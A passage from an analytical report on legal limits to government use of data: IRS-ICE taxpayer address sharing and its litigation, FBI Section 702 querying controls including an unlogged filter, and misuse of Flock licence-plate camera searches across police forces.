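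*IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the district judge in Washington who had already stopped the sharing, concluded that the IRS had broken the law about 42,000 times. She counted every disclosure for which the IRS had failed to check the address ICE supplied, whereas Romo had counted the entries in which that address was visibly defective. The judge's count better measures whether the limit worked, because the check offered no protection when the IRS skipped it, even if the entry happened to be correct.

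The admission also contradicted what the government had told the appeals court in Washington four months earlier, that the IRS would not answer a request unless it included the taxpayer's name and address.

### Why the rulings differ

Three groups of organisations brought separate cases that challenged different things. Centro de Trabajadores Unidos and other immigrant organisations sued over the agreement itself in March 2025, before the IRS had shared any addresses. A district judge refused to block it, and the appeals court in Washington upheld that refusal on 24 February 2026. Judge Edwards found the text of the statute "crystal clear". He read (i)(2) to mean that addresses do not count as information from the taxpayer, and he found nothing there that prevents an agency from asking for an address alone. The organisations pointed to a 1982 congressional report that supported their reading,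 and the government had a 1981 Senate committee report that supported its own, but the court would not let legislative history override plain wording. It also held that the IRS manual lacked the force of law, and that the agreement was a policy statement without legal effect, which courts cannot review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs challenges to agency decisions. The court did not consider whether the actual disclosures were legal.

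The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit, challenged those disclosures together with two unions and a business group. In *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025), Kollar-Kotelly ruled on 21 November 2025 that the disclosures violated (i)(2). The request named no tax periods and no specific reason for each person, the IRS had not checked ICE's addresses, and the recipient was not personally working on the cases. She also found that the IRS had abandoned its policy of strict confidentiality without explaining why or considering the people who relied on it. She prohibited further disclosures that did not strictly comply with the statute and ordered the IRS to notify the court before making any it considered lawful, as Bloomberg Government's *DHS Access to IRS Taxpayer Info Blocked in Federal Court* reported.

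The government appealed, relying on the *Centro* decision. At the hearing, its lawyer argued that the agreement was not a reviewable decision. Judge Patricia Millett, who had also sat in *Centro*, replied by citing Romo's declaration, "Don't tell us this policy doesn't exist, here it is" (Bloomberg Government, *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*). On 8 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the injunction. This ruling is consistent with *Centro* because the matching procedure departed from the agreement, which made it a separate decision that the court could review. The court found that the procedure probably broke the law in at least two ways, by not requiring ICE to supply an address and by not limiting disclosure to the people working on each case.

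In the third case, community organisations in Massachusetts and elsewhere sued ICE as well as the IRS. On 5 February 2026 Judge Talwani prohibited ICE from viewing, copying or using the addresses it had received. She held that one official could not be personally engaged in more than a million investigations. She also found that ICE could not separate permitted from forbidden uses, because the same officers begin an investigation and later decide whether to recommend prosecution or pursue deportation. An officer who has learned an address for a criminal case cannot disregard it if the case becomes civil. A limit that depends on an official's purpose is hard to enforce when the same official has both a permitted and a forbidden purpose.

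### The government's case

In its appeal to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, the government argues that it had to disclose the information. The statute provides that the IRS "shall disclose" it after receiving a valid request, and *Centro* confirmed that an address alone can qualify. The government also notes that federal law already requires noncitizens to tell the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, where they live. It adds that the agreement covers only people with final removal orders, and that the organisations' fear of mistaken arrests depends on assuming that officials will make errors. Shaw (2026), in *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*, summarises these arguments. In the Washington case, the government had argued that an officer can be personally and directly engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level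 view of an agency's data.

The textual argument about addresses is strong, and an appeals court has accepted it. The duty to report an address also weakens the claim that these people were entitled to hide theirs from ICE. But Congress did not make tax confidentiality depend on whether someone owes the same information to another agency. The argument about recipients is weaker still, because if overseeing a programme counts as personal engagement in every case within it, almost any senior official could receive almost any record.

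The First Circuit heard the appeal on 7 October 2026. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reported that the judges repeatedly suggested the government's approach could let it target nearly anyone's returns. No ruling had been reported by early December. The government has warned that a First Circuit decision against the agreement itself would conflict with *Centro*.

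### Undoing a disclosure

Kollar-Kotelly's injunction came 106 days after the transfer, and Talwani's order against ICE came almost six months after it. The courts were slow partly because the agreement largely repeated the statute, so the organisations had little unlawful conduct to point to before the transfer. The evidence that won the later cases, such as the single recipient and the unchecked addresses, existed only once the IRS had processed ICE's list.

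By then ICE had begun to use the data. Its technology staff compared it with ICE's own list, identified about 33,000 updated addresses and made the data available to another team. Talwani held that the comparison was itself an unlawful use, because the people who made it were not investigating any of the cases. The data was then stored on the government computer of an unnamed "lead architect". ICE said that no one else had access. It intended to load the data into its databases later, marked only for use in criminal investigations. If it had done so before the injunctions, a court would have had far more copies to trace.

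Officers may remember an address even after a court orders their agency to delete the file containing it. If ICE later arrests someone at home, that person will struggle to prove that ICE got the address from the IRS rather than another source, such as the licence plate data that immigration officers also search. Kollar-Kotelly's requirement of advance notice avoids this problem by allowing a challenge before the data are shared. The government complained that the requirement amounted to pre-clearance, but the appeals court upheld it, reasoning that unlawful disclosures would be "difficult or impossible to remedy", as FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reported.

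The criminal penalties did not prevent the transfer. They apply only to wilful disclosure, and officials who believed that a request substantially complied could claim good faith. Federal prosecutors also work for the Justice Department, which was defending the transfer in court. In the earlier inequality, the loss *L* was large but the chance *p* of suffering it was small. The September ruling may have raised *p*, because the court declared the IRS "on notice twice over", which will make it harder for officials to call another such disclosure a mistake.

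The statute was more useful as a checklist for IRS staff, who used its requirements to turn down two requests that each covered more than seven million people, without waiting for a court. The checklist was less effective against the third request, which ICE had adapted to the earlier objections. Oversight within the executive branch came later, in June 2026, when the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS-ICE data-sharing agreement did not meet requirements for protecting taxpayer data (Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says*).

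### Whether immigrants file fewer returns

Some evidence suggests that immigrants have stopped filing tax returns, but it is limited. The lead organisation in the Massachusetts case, which helps people prepare their taxes, reported fewer returns, lower revenue and falling attendance. Other organisations said that members who had filed for years were now afraid to. These accounts come from litigants who needed to show harm, and the government disputes that they prove a loss of filings. It is also unclear from the accounts how much of the fear came from the tax agreement and how much from the wider deportation campaign.

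The largest figure is a projection by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, that the policy could cost more than $300 billion in tax revenue between 2026 and 2035. A coalition of 103 organisations cited it as evidence of an effect that was already measurable, but it is a forecast of how people will respond, and only counts of returns over several filing seasons can test it. If it is roughly right, the government as a whole would lose about $30 billion a year by weakening the limit. ICE, which wants the addresses, would bear little of that loss directly, so the loss gives it little reason to hold back.

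## FBI searches of foreign-intelligence data

The IRS sent its addresses to ICE in one transfer, which courts could later examine. The FBI, by contrast, has searched foreign-intelligence data thousands of times, and no judge approves the searches individually. Internal rules are the main protection for Americans whose messages are in the data, and the Justice Department enforces those rules by auditing the FBI's records of its searches. FBI staff broke the rules on a large scale until about 2021, and compliance has since improved greatly. But in August 2024 the auditors learned of a search tool whose use the FBI had never recorded.

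### How Americans' messages enter the database

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in force from 2008, lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes the procedure in its annual statistical report (ODNI 2026). Each year the government submits certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that works largely in secret. The certifications state what kinds of intelligence the government wants, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments. Once the court approves them, the agencies choose individual targets themselves and compel American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration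 of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The government may not target Americans under Section 702. But when a target emails an American, the agencies receive that message too. They call this incidental collection. The FBI receives only data from targets relevant to its own full national-security investigations, about 3.7% of all targets in 2024.

A query is a search of the stored data for a term such as a name or telephone number. It is a "US person query" if the term is likely to identify an American, a permanent resident, or certain companies and associations. The FBI's court-approved rules allow a query only if the employee is looking for foreign intelligence, has specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and designs the search to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. These rules are use limits because the government already has the messages.

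### What the yearly counts measure

The government publishes the number of US person queries for years that run from December to November.

| Year ending in November | FBI queries about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figures up to 2024 come from *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The last figure comes from an FBI letter to Congress, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

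The FBI originally reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021, but that count included repeated searches for the same term. The FBI now removes these repeats, which lowers the 2022 figure from about 200,000 to 119,383, a larger proportional drop than for 2021. Comparing 3.4 million with 5,518 mixes the two methods, but the table uses the newer one throughout and still shows a fall of more than 99%.

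The year 2021 is also a poor baseline. Most of that year's increase came from one investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. Until mid-2021, the FBI's software also included Section 702 data by default when an employee searched several databases at once, so the early counts include many unintended searches. The count still fell 99% from 2020, before the hacking investigation, to 2024.

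### Improper searches

The auditors are lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD), which also represents the government before the surveillance court. They found few problems until about 2016, when improper queries began to increase. Some FBI employees misunderstood the standard and ran searches on whole groups of people for a shared reason, such as vetting them for damaging information, without specific facts about each person. With a batch tool, one such mistake could produce thousands of improper queries. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

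The FBI's first reforms did not solve the problem. In 2020 and 2021 NSD reported a batch search for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, another for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and searches for members of Congress and for people suspected of involvement in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. In 2021 it also found more than 60,000 mislabelled queries. Over 90% of these concerned Americans but carried the label for foreigners, which removed the extra protections.

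The rules on criminal investigations were no more effective. From 2018, the FBI needed a court order to view the results of certain queries run only to find evidence of a crime. It never applied for one, and the Justice Department reported several violations. When the department said that the FBI had run no such queries about Americans in three months, the court replied that this "strains credulity".

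Unlike the official in Kerr's example who tracked his wife, many of the employees apparently believed their searches were proper, and some did not know they were searching Section 702 data. Heavier penalties alone would have had little effect on them.

### Five controls

In June and August 2021, the FBI changed its two main search systems so that employees had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. The systems had originally included the data by default so that staff would not miss a threat. The number of queries dropped immediately, and the court could see no explanation other than the new default. This control worked without anyone having to detect or punish violations, but it does not stop an employee from deliberately running an improper search.

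It took the FBI three attempts to get employees to explain their queries about Americans in writing. From 2019, employees had to justify such a query before viewing the contents it found, but they could choose a standard reason from a menu. The court doubted that choosing from a menu amounted to a statement of facts, so in late 2021 the FBI required employees to write their own explanation. Some still found ways to read the results without entering one. Since September 2023, they have had to write the explanation before running the search. The share of audited queries that failed the legal standard fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to below 1% in the year starting April 2024. The inspector general thinks written reasons contributed, but other reforms took effect in the same period.

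Prior approval began in June 2021 for batches of 100 or more queries, and since September 2023 every batch has needed a lawyer's approval. NSD had found tens of thousands of improper batch queries from 2019 to 2021, but has found only two since September 2023 that failed the legal standard. In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which put most of the existing controls into law and required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every query about an American, except where a search could help prevent death or serious injury. It also banned most queries whose sole purpose is to find evidence of a crime. A query that also seeks foreign intelligence can still go ahead, so this limit depends partly on how an employee describes the purpose.

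The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians, candidates and journalists. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had refused several requests, but the FBI keeps no record of refusals, so nobody can check how strict he was. The 2024 act also bars political appointees from approving these searches. Abbate's successor, Dan Bongino, had not been a career FBI employee, but the FBI's personnel office classed his appointment as a career one because it had followed the usual process for deputy directors. Under that interpretation, the bar applies only to the FBI director. Congress presumably wanted to stop political loyalists from approving searches, and a rule based on appointment category is a weak way to do that.

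The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) now reviews every query that the FBI labels as about an American, and the 2024 act gives it 180 days to do so. NSD receives logs from the FBI each week but cannot access the search systems itself. The FBI's internal audit office reviews the same queries. In early 2025, that office's national-security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts. The FBI later abolished the position of assistant director in charge of the office.

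Under penalties introduced in June 2023, an employee who negligently breaks the rules loses access to the data until retrained. Further violations within two years bring closer supervision and possibly permanent loss of access. By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. In one of the six, an employee had labelled a query about an American as foreign to see the results without writing a reason. The FBI referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

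### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general's report covers the year after the 2024 act took effect. NSD reviewed about 9,089 queries labelled as being about Americans, a count that exceeds the official yearly figures partly because it includes repeated searches. NSD found that 127 of the queries broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Sixty-eight of the 127 failed the legal standard. In 37 of those 68, an employee had mistyped the search term, and in another 13 the employee had searched more broadly than the approval allowed. The remaining 18, about one in 500 of all the queries reviewed, lacked enough facts to justify the search.

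The inspector general concluded that the widespread improper searching of earlier years appeared to have ended, but considered one year too short to show the improvement would last. The inspector general also relied on NSD's judgement of each query instead of reviewing the queries independently.

NSD checks only samples of the queries labelled as foreign. In one set of 10,667, it found 64 (0.6%) that were actually about Americans. That error rate is low, and a single employee working from outdated guidance caused many of the labelling errors NSD found that year. But a wrong label also removes a query from full review, so the 98.6% rate does not cover such searches.

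### The filter

The inspector general also described a filter that let FBI employees search for Americans without any of these controls. An employee could open a foreign target's messages and see a list of everyone who had communicated with that target. Selecting a name displayed only that person's messages. If the person was American, the employee had in effect run a US person query. But the system did not treat the selection as a query, so it did not prompt the employee for a reason or approval, and it kept no record of the search.

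NSD learned of the filter in August 2024. Its lawyers sometimes watch FBI staff use the system during visits and have found other problematic functions this way. NSD notified the court promptly but took several months to conclude that using the filter counted as a query under the statute. The FBI disabled the filter in early 2025 and restored it later that year, after changing the system to record the filter's use and apply the usual controls.

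NSD thought most of these searches would probably have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed a search that an employee had already run. That is a reasonable argument that the searches were likely to find foreign intelligence, but it is less reassuring about the special protections for Americans. If the original search was for a foreigner, nobody had to approve it or write down a reason, and the employee could then pick out an American correspondent with no further check.

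The surveillance court can restrict or end the programme if the agencies' compliance is poor. NSD told the court that the old data needed to judge the filter searches were unavailable, but the court still renewed the government's main certifications on 18 March 2025. It reportedly renewed them again in March 2026, but that order remains secret. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* notes that the two leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, one from each party, asked the government to declassify and publish the order within 15 days. Until it is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the court found further problems.

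This was a failure by reinterpretation, although no evidence suggests that anyone at the FBI intended it. The statute defines a query broadly enough to include the filter, but in practice the software determined which searches employees had to justify and which auditors saw. An audit log can reveal misuse only of the functions it records, and audit tools for police searches of licence-plate cameras have the same weakness.

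### Whether the reforms work

The Brennan Center, a research and advocacy group that wants these searches to require court approval, argues in Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* that the filter makes the official account of success unreliable. The FBI did not count the filter searches, so the true totals for 2024 and 2025 and the true compliance rate are unknown. Similar tools may exist in other systems. According to California Insider, Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, told the House in June 2026 that the FBI did not know how many such searches its staff had run in 2025.

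The Brennan Center is right about the totals, but the inspector general's evidence of improvement does not depend on them. Staff made far fewer mistakes in the searches that auditors could see, and the large improper batches nearly disappeared. The filter also cannot explain the first big drop, which followed directly from the new default in 2021. The later fall, from 57,094 queries in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, is more doubtful, because some employees may have switched to the filter as ordinary queries came to require more paperwork. There is no evidence that they did, but without records nobody can rule it out.

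The 2025 increase is also ambiguous. The Record noted that the FBI's letter did not explain it. Agents may have run more searches, or the total may have risen because the FBI began counting filter searches during that year.

Some FBI and NSD staff worry instead that the controls have discouraged legitimate searches. Witnesses described "audit fatigue" to the inspector general and said colleagues called the penalties "FISA jail". None of the employees who ran queries said they were reluctant themselves, and no agency has studied why the number of searches fell. If these fears are justified, part of the drop came from legitimate searches that staff did not run.

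The Brennan Center would replace much of the internal oversight with a requirement that the FBI get a court order before reading Americans' messages. An agent with a weak case would risk only a refusal, not a disciplinary process. The government used to object that courts could not handle 200,000 applications a year, but that objection is much weaker at a few thousand. Courts have begun to move in this direction. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that a query about an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, and a lower court later ruled in the same case that the government's searches had been unconstitutional. The appeals court's holding is close to Lipman's proposal to treat a later use of data as a separate search.

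A judge would be more independent than an FBI lawyer. But a warrant rule would not have caught the filter searches, because agents would have sought warrants only for what they and their software classified as queries. Auditors would still need direct access to the search systems, or at least regular tests of every function that displays the data.

### An expiry date that did not stop collection

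Every time Congress has passed or renewed Section 702, it has set an expiry date. The expiry date is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it harder to abandon a promise later. As with Germany's cabotage exception, supporters need another vote to keep the power, and critics can demand new limits in return. Congress renewed the law in 2012 without substantive changes, but it added rules on queries in 2018 and 2024. In 2024, an amendment requiring warrants failed in the House by a single vote.

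Congress renewed the law for two years in 2024, extended it briefly, then let it lapse on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

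The collection continued anyway, because the court's year-long certifications and the orders that require companies to supply data remain valid if the statute expires. The Brennan Center points out that the court settled this in 2008, when an earlier law lapsed and Yahoo refused to comply with such an order. The present certifications date from 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027.

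This grace period protects the government from suddenly losing intelligence because of a failed vote. The government says over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702 data (Michigan Public, 2026). But the grace period weakens the expiry date as a threat, because the agencies lose nothing for nine months. One safeguard had an earlier end date than the collection. The 2024 act required NSD to audit every query about an American only until 20 April 2026 at the latest. NSD can continue the audits voluntarily, as the inspector general recommended, but voluntary audits are easier to cut when staff or money run short.

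By early December 2026 Congress had not renewed the law, although the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA had asked it to. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees also wanted the law renewed before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and longtime critic of the programme, opposed renewing it without major reforms. Dozens of House members from both parties asked for a separate vote, according to Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026).

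The new Congress will have Democratic majorities that are more likely to demand a warrant requirement. If the law is still expired when they take over, they will have about ten weeks to negotiate before the certifications run out. Renewing the law as part of the defence bill would remove that opportunity, since few members would vote down the whole bill over one surveillance power.

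## Licence plate cameras shared between police forces

The FBI's searches of foreign-intelligence data involve one agency, one set of rules and one main team of auditors. Limits are harder to make credible for American police forces that use licence plate cameras from Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta. Each city or state sets its own limits on the use of its data, but thousands of forces search it through one system that Flock runs. A city's limit therefore holds only if Flock configures the system correctly and officers elsewhere follow rules that their own chiefs did not make.

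### How a search reaches another force's cameras

A Flock camera photographs every vehicle that passes. Software reads the plate, identifies features such as the make, colour and bumper stickers, and stores them in a central database with the time and place. Police can search for a plate or a description, or ask for an alert when a wanted car passes. Flock has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, according to Watford (2026), a reporter for the news service Stateline.

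The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) explains how sharing works. Each customer can keep its network of cameras private, open it to agencies it names, or open it to all police customers within a certain distance, in the state or in the country. Ticking one box in the settings opens it to the whole country. An officer can then search every open network at once, without approval from the other forces. The police department in Renton, near Seattle, listed 91 organisations as sharing with it, but its officers' searches covered up to 6,511 networks.

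Flock gives each customer two monthly audit logs, one of searches by the customer's own staff and one of outsiders' searches of the customer's cameras. The logs include the plate searched for, but not whether the search found anything.

### Sharing that the vendor switched on

California bars its police from sharing plate data outside the state. The city of Mountain View also required its police chief, or someone the chief chose, to approve each Californian agency's access. But Flock let agencies nationwide search the city's first camera from August to November 2024 without permission, and several federal agencies did, according to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). A statewide setting also opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to agencies that the police had not approved, and it stayed on until January 2026. The local newspaper,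 Mountain View Voice (2026), counted more than 250 such agencies, which ran roughly 600,000 searches in about a year.

The police had audited the system regularly but had mostly checked their own officers. A records request from the newspaper helped prompt the deeper review that found the open settings. Flock had not kept its records from 2024, so it could not tell whether the federal searches had returned any data.

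In *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026), Flock Safety admitted that out-of-state police had been able to search several Californian forces' cameras. It could not always establish why, because it had not logged changes to the settings. It now logs them and prevents Californian agencies from sharing outside the state. Flock also said it never shares customers' data without explicit permission, which is hard to reconcile with not knowing who opened the camera networks to outside police.

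Responsibility is less clear in Illinois, where a 2023 law forbids sharing plate data with police who are investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants. In June 2025 the office of Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced a sample audit of data sharing by 12 local agencies, according to the television station WAND. In August the office found that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) search cameras in the state. They were among about 80,000 cameras nationwide that CBP had searched, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025).

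Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. It conceded that its compliance procedures had been too weak but denied breaking the law, according to *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025). Giannoulias said that the company's leaders had not known about the CBP pilot. If so, they could not have answered customers accurately about federal access, much as Singapore's minister could not give an accurate answer when he forgot about police powers.

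In Washington state, the university researchers found Border Patrol searches in the logs of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised them. At least eight other agencies had opened their networks to the Border Patrol directly. The researchers could not tell whether the ten departments had turned on the nationwide option or whether Flock had bypassed their choices. Flock replied in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that the researchers' report contained many factual errors. Police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood learned of the searches only when the researchers told them, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*.

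Flock's contracts give it little financial reason to avoid such mistakes. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), from Berkeley, California, examined the agreement Flock had proposed to the city. Flock would not need the city's consent for any upgrade it considered necessary to stay competitive. The agreement capped Flock's liability at one year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme, even if its error exposed the city's data to federal agencies. The city could leave early only if Flock went out of business, or committed a serious breach and failed to fix it within 30 days.

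### Searches as a favour

Correct settings do not stop an authorised officer from searching on behalf of someone without access. In May 2026 San Francisco's police discovered 299 improper searches made over about a year. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information among police agencies, had legitimate access to the city's data. It let analysts from the Western States Information Network search the data at night, and they ran searches for federal and out-of-state agencies. The analysts were apparently unaware that California law prohibited this, Mission Local (2026) reported.

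The agencies they helped included the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals and the Idaho state police, and the reasons ranged from homicide to poaching. ICE was not on the list, but it could still have received plate data through the IRS, which was on the list and had already given ICE taxpayers' addresses. The police chief, Derrick Lew, could not say what the analysts had passed on because the log recorded searches but not results, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026).

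According to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*, the police stressed that the 299 searches were only 0.005% of the total, which implies about six million searches of one city's cameras in a year. Each improper search also covered 531 to 763 other agencies, and San Francisco was the first to notice. Flock's spokesperson pointed out that the system had not malfunctioned and that its logs had allowed the police to find the problem, but the logs did not prevent a year of unlawful searches.

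In Washington state, federal homeland-security investigators informally requested Flock searches by emailing police mailing lists, and officers from several forces ran them. In May 2025 a Yakima County sheriff's employee ran two searches across 89 networks and entered "ICE" as the reason. Journalists at 404 Media discovered that this was happening nationwide only because officers had typed such words into the log.

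### Schools, job applicants and loud music

Many questionable searches happened without a wrong setting or a secret favour. In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an analysis of millions of logged searches. It showed that school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These were over half of the school police's searches, and some covered more than 5,800 networks. The district defended them as a way to protect a sought-after school system from residency fraud.

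Other forces used the cameras to vet job applicants. Police in Little Elm, Texas, ran ten searches across 6,306 networks, giving "EMPLOYMENT" as the reason. Officers at 26 agencies ran searches over noise complaints, including loud exhausts and house parties. A few entries may be misleading. One North Carolina force logged "Employment Background", but its chief told the EFF that the investigator had worded the entry badly and was looking into a possible breach of a protective order.

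A sharing network makes function creep much easier. Normally a holder has to loosen its own rules before anyone can use its data for a new purpose. On Flock's system, a school district a thousand miles away may use a town's cameras to check enrolments, even though the town bought them to find stolen cars and hasn't loosened its rules. The town's data are then protected only as well as the least strict force with access protects them. A single force can extend a new use to thousands of networks at once, without the small steps that Koops described.

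### Officers who tracked people they knew

Kerr's jealous official has many real counterparts. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reported that the Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of unauthorised searches by August 2026, often by men looking for wives, girlfriends or former partners. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing over such cameras, includes a Georgia police chief who tracked his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

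The penalties for misusing plate data depend on the state. In San Jose, California, an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been. The police fired him, but prosecutors did not bring charges, partly because the state's law on unauthorised searches does not cover plate data. In Georgia, prosecutors can charge an officer with misuse of a plate-reader system.

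### The changes of August 2026

Flock's chief executive announced new controls on 13 August (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). The company cut its recommended retention period from 30 days to seven, but data can be kept longer as evidence. Existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change them. Cities can also now limit outside forces' searches of their cameras to the types of offence they choose.

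By the end of 2026, officers must attach a case code to every search except in an emergency, and administrators will review the exceptions. Every police customer must also use Audit Assistance, software that looks for abnormal searches in the logs. Flock introduced it in April 2026, and more than a third of customers had adopted it voluntarily by August. The software flags, for example, an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*). If a user's searches meet set criteria for abnormal behaviour, Flock will suspend the account until an administrator reviews it.

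In August, the sheriff's office in Bibb County, Georgia, arrested three of its deputies on charges that included stalking, after what it said were three searches flagged by Flock's auditing software. Each deputy had a personal relationship with the person involved, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. The sheriff, David Davis, still called Flock "a very good tool". In Savannah, the police fired six employees after the software identified suspicious searches. "The safeguards worked", the mayor said (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*).

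The Georgia cases show that the software finds misuse that supervisors had missed. One officer in Polk County allegedly misused the system in 2024 and 2025, but state investigators announced her arrest only in August 2026. The cases do not show how much misuse remains. In its response to Flock, the American Civil Liberties Union observed that nobody can tell whether the software catches 95% of offenders or 5%, because no independent evaluator has tested it (ACLU (2026)). Checking a random sample of searches against the case files could show how many of the improper ones the software had flagged.

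### When the stated reason is false

Flock has long required a reason for each search, but officers have often given useless ones. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. Flock later replaced free text with a menu of offences. The ACLU objects that a menu just gives officers acceptable answers. The surveillance court saw the same weakness in the FBI's menu of standard reasons.

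Flock also blocks searches in California whose stated reason mentions immigration. This stops officers who didn't know the rule, but anyone determined to search can word the reason differently. The block may also make auditing harder, since the searches for ICE came to light because officers had described them honestly. The campaign group S.T.O.P. found signs that officers in New York had already hidden some immigration searches behind vague reasons.

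A case code is harder to invent, but an officer can attach a genuine code to an unrelated plate, and only someone who compares the search with the case file will notice. Reviewing each of San Francisco's six million yearly searches for one minute would take 100,000 hours, the work of about 50 full-time staff. Forces therefore have to rely on samples and on software that looks for patterns.

Patterns in searches and account use can reveal misuse whatever reason the officer gives. Looking up the same car every night stands out, as does using an account after its owner has left the force, but a single search for an ex-partner under a plausible case number doesn't. Keeping data for less time helps because officers must search repeatedly to track someone, which is easier to detect. One search can reveal a month of someone's movements if data is kept for 30 days, but an officer would need at least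 five searches to cover the same month if it is kept for seven.

Searches run as favours for other agencies are harder to find because the stated reason may be true. An analyst who helps police in Idaho with a homicide can correctly enter "homicide", but the search is unlawful because of who receives the result. Flock's log has no field for the recipient, so auditors would also need to see emails and requests between agencies.

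Someone also has to read the logs. When the Washington researchers asked the town of Sedro-Woolley for its audit reports, the town replied that it had none because it had never run an audit.

### New laws and cancelled contracts

Police forces argue that the cameras are useful enough to justify the effort of controlling them. San Francisco's police say the cameras contributed to a historic fall in crime, and Mountain View's chief called them essential even after the breach. Flock says its technology helps solve more than a million crimes a year and helped locate over 1,000 missing people in July 2026. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show how many cases police would have solved without the cameras. They also show little about how much nationwide sharing helps, since a force can search for a stolen car locally first.

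Some states now set the limits themselves instead of leaving them to local forces. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) took effect on 30 March. Police may use plate readers to investigate felonies and gross misdemeanours, to find stolen vehicles or missing people, and for a few other purposes. They must delete the data after 21 days unless they need it as evidence, and may share it only in court proceedings (Goldstein-Street, *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras*, 2026). The law also bans use for immigration enforcement.

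However, the same law exempts plate-reader data from public-records requests, according to MRSC's *Closing the Blinds*. The exemption protects drivers, because otherwise anyone could request a record of their movements. But records requests exposed the Border Patrol's searches. If the exemption extends to the audit logs, it will remove one of the few outside checks that have worked.

In Missouri, an executive order of September 2026 requires monthly audits, and records not tied to an active investigation must be deleted within 30 days. Wyoming's legislators have considered a three-minute limit on keeping records of plates that match no investigation or violation. That would prevent most misuse, since there would be almost no history to search, but police who learned of a crime an hour after it happened could no longer trace a car.

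More than 50 agencies or communities cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or switched off cameras between January and mid-August 2026, according to DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras. Mountain View's council voted unanimously to leave, and Evanston and Oak Park in Illinois had ended their contracts in 2025. These departures probably did more than the liability clauses to persuade Flock to change, though they are a small share of its thousands of customers. Leaving also only partly protects a city's residents, because they still drive past cameras in neighbouring towns and outside shops such as Home Depot and Lowe's, which share their data with police.

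## Cockpit recorders and flight data in aviation

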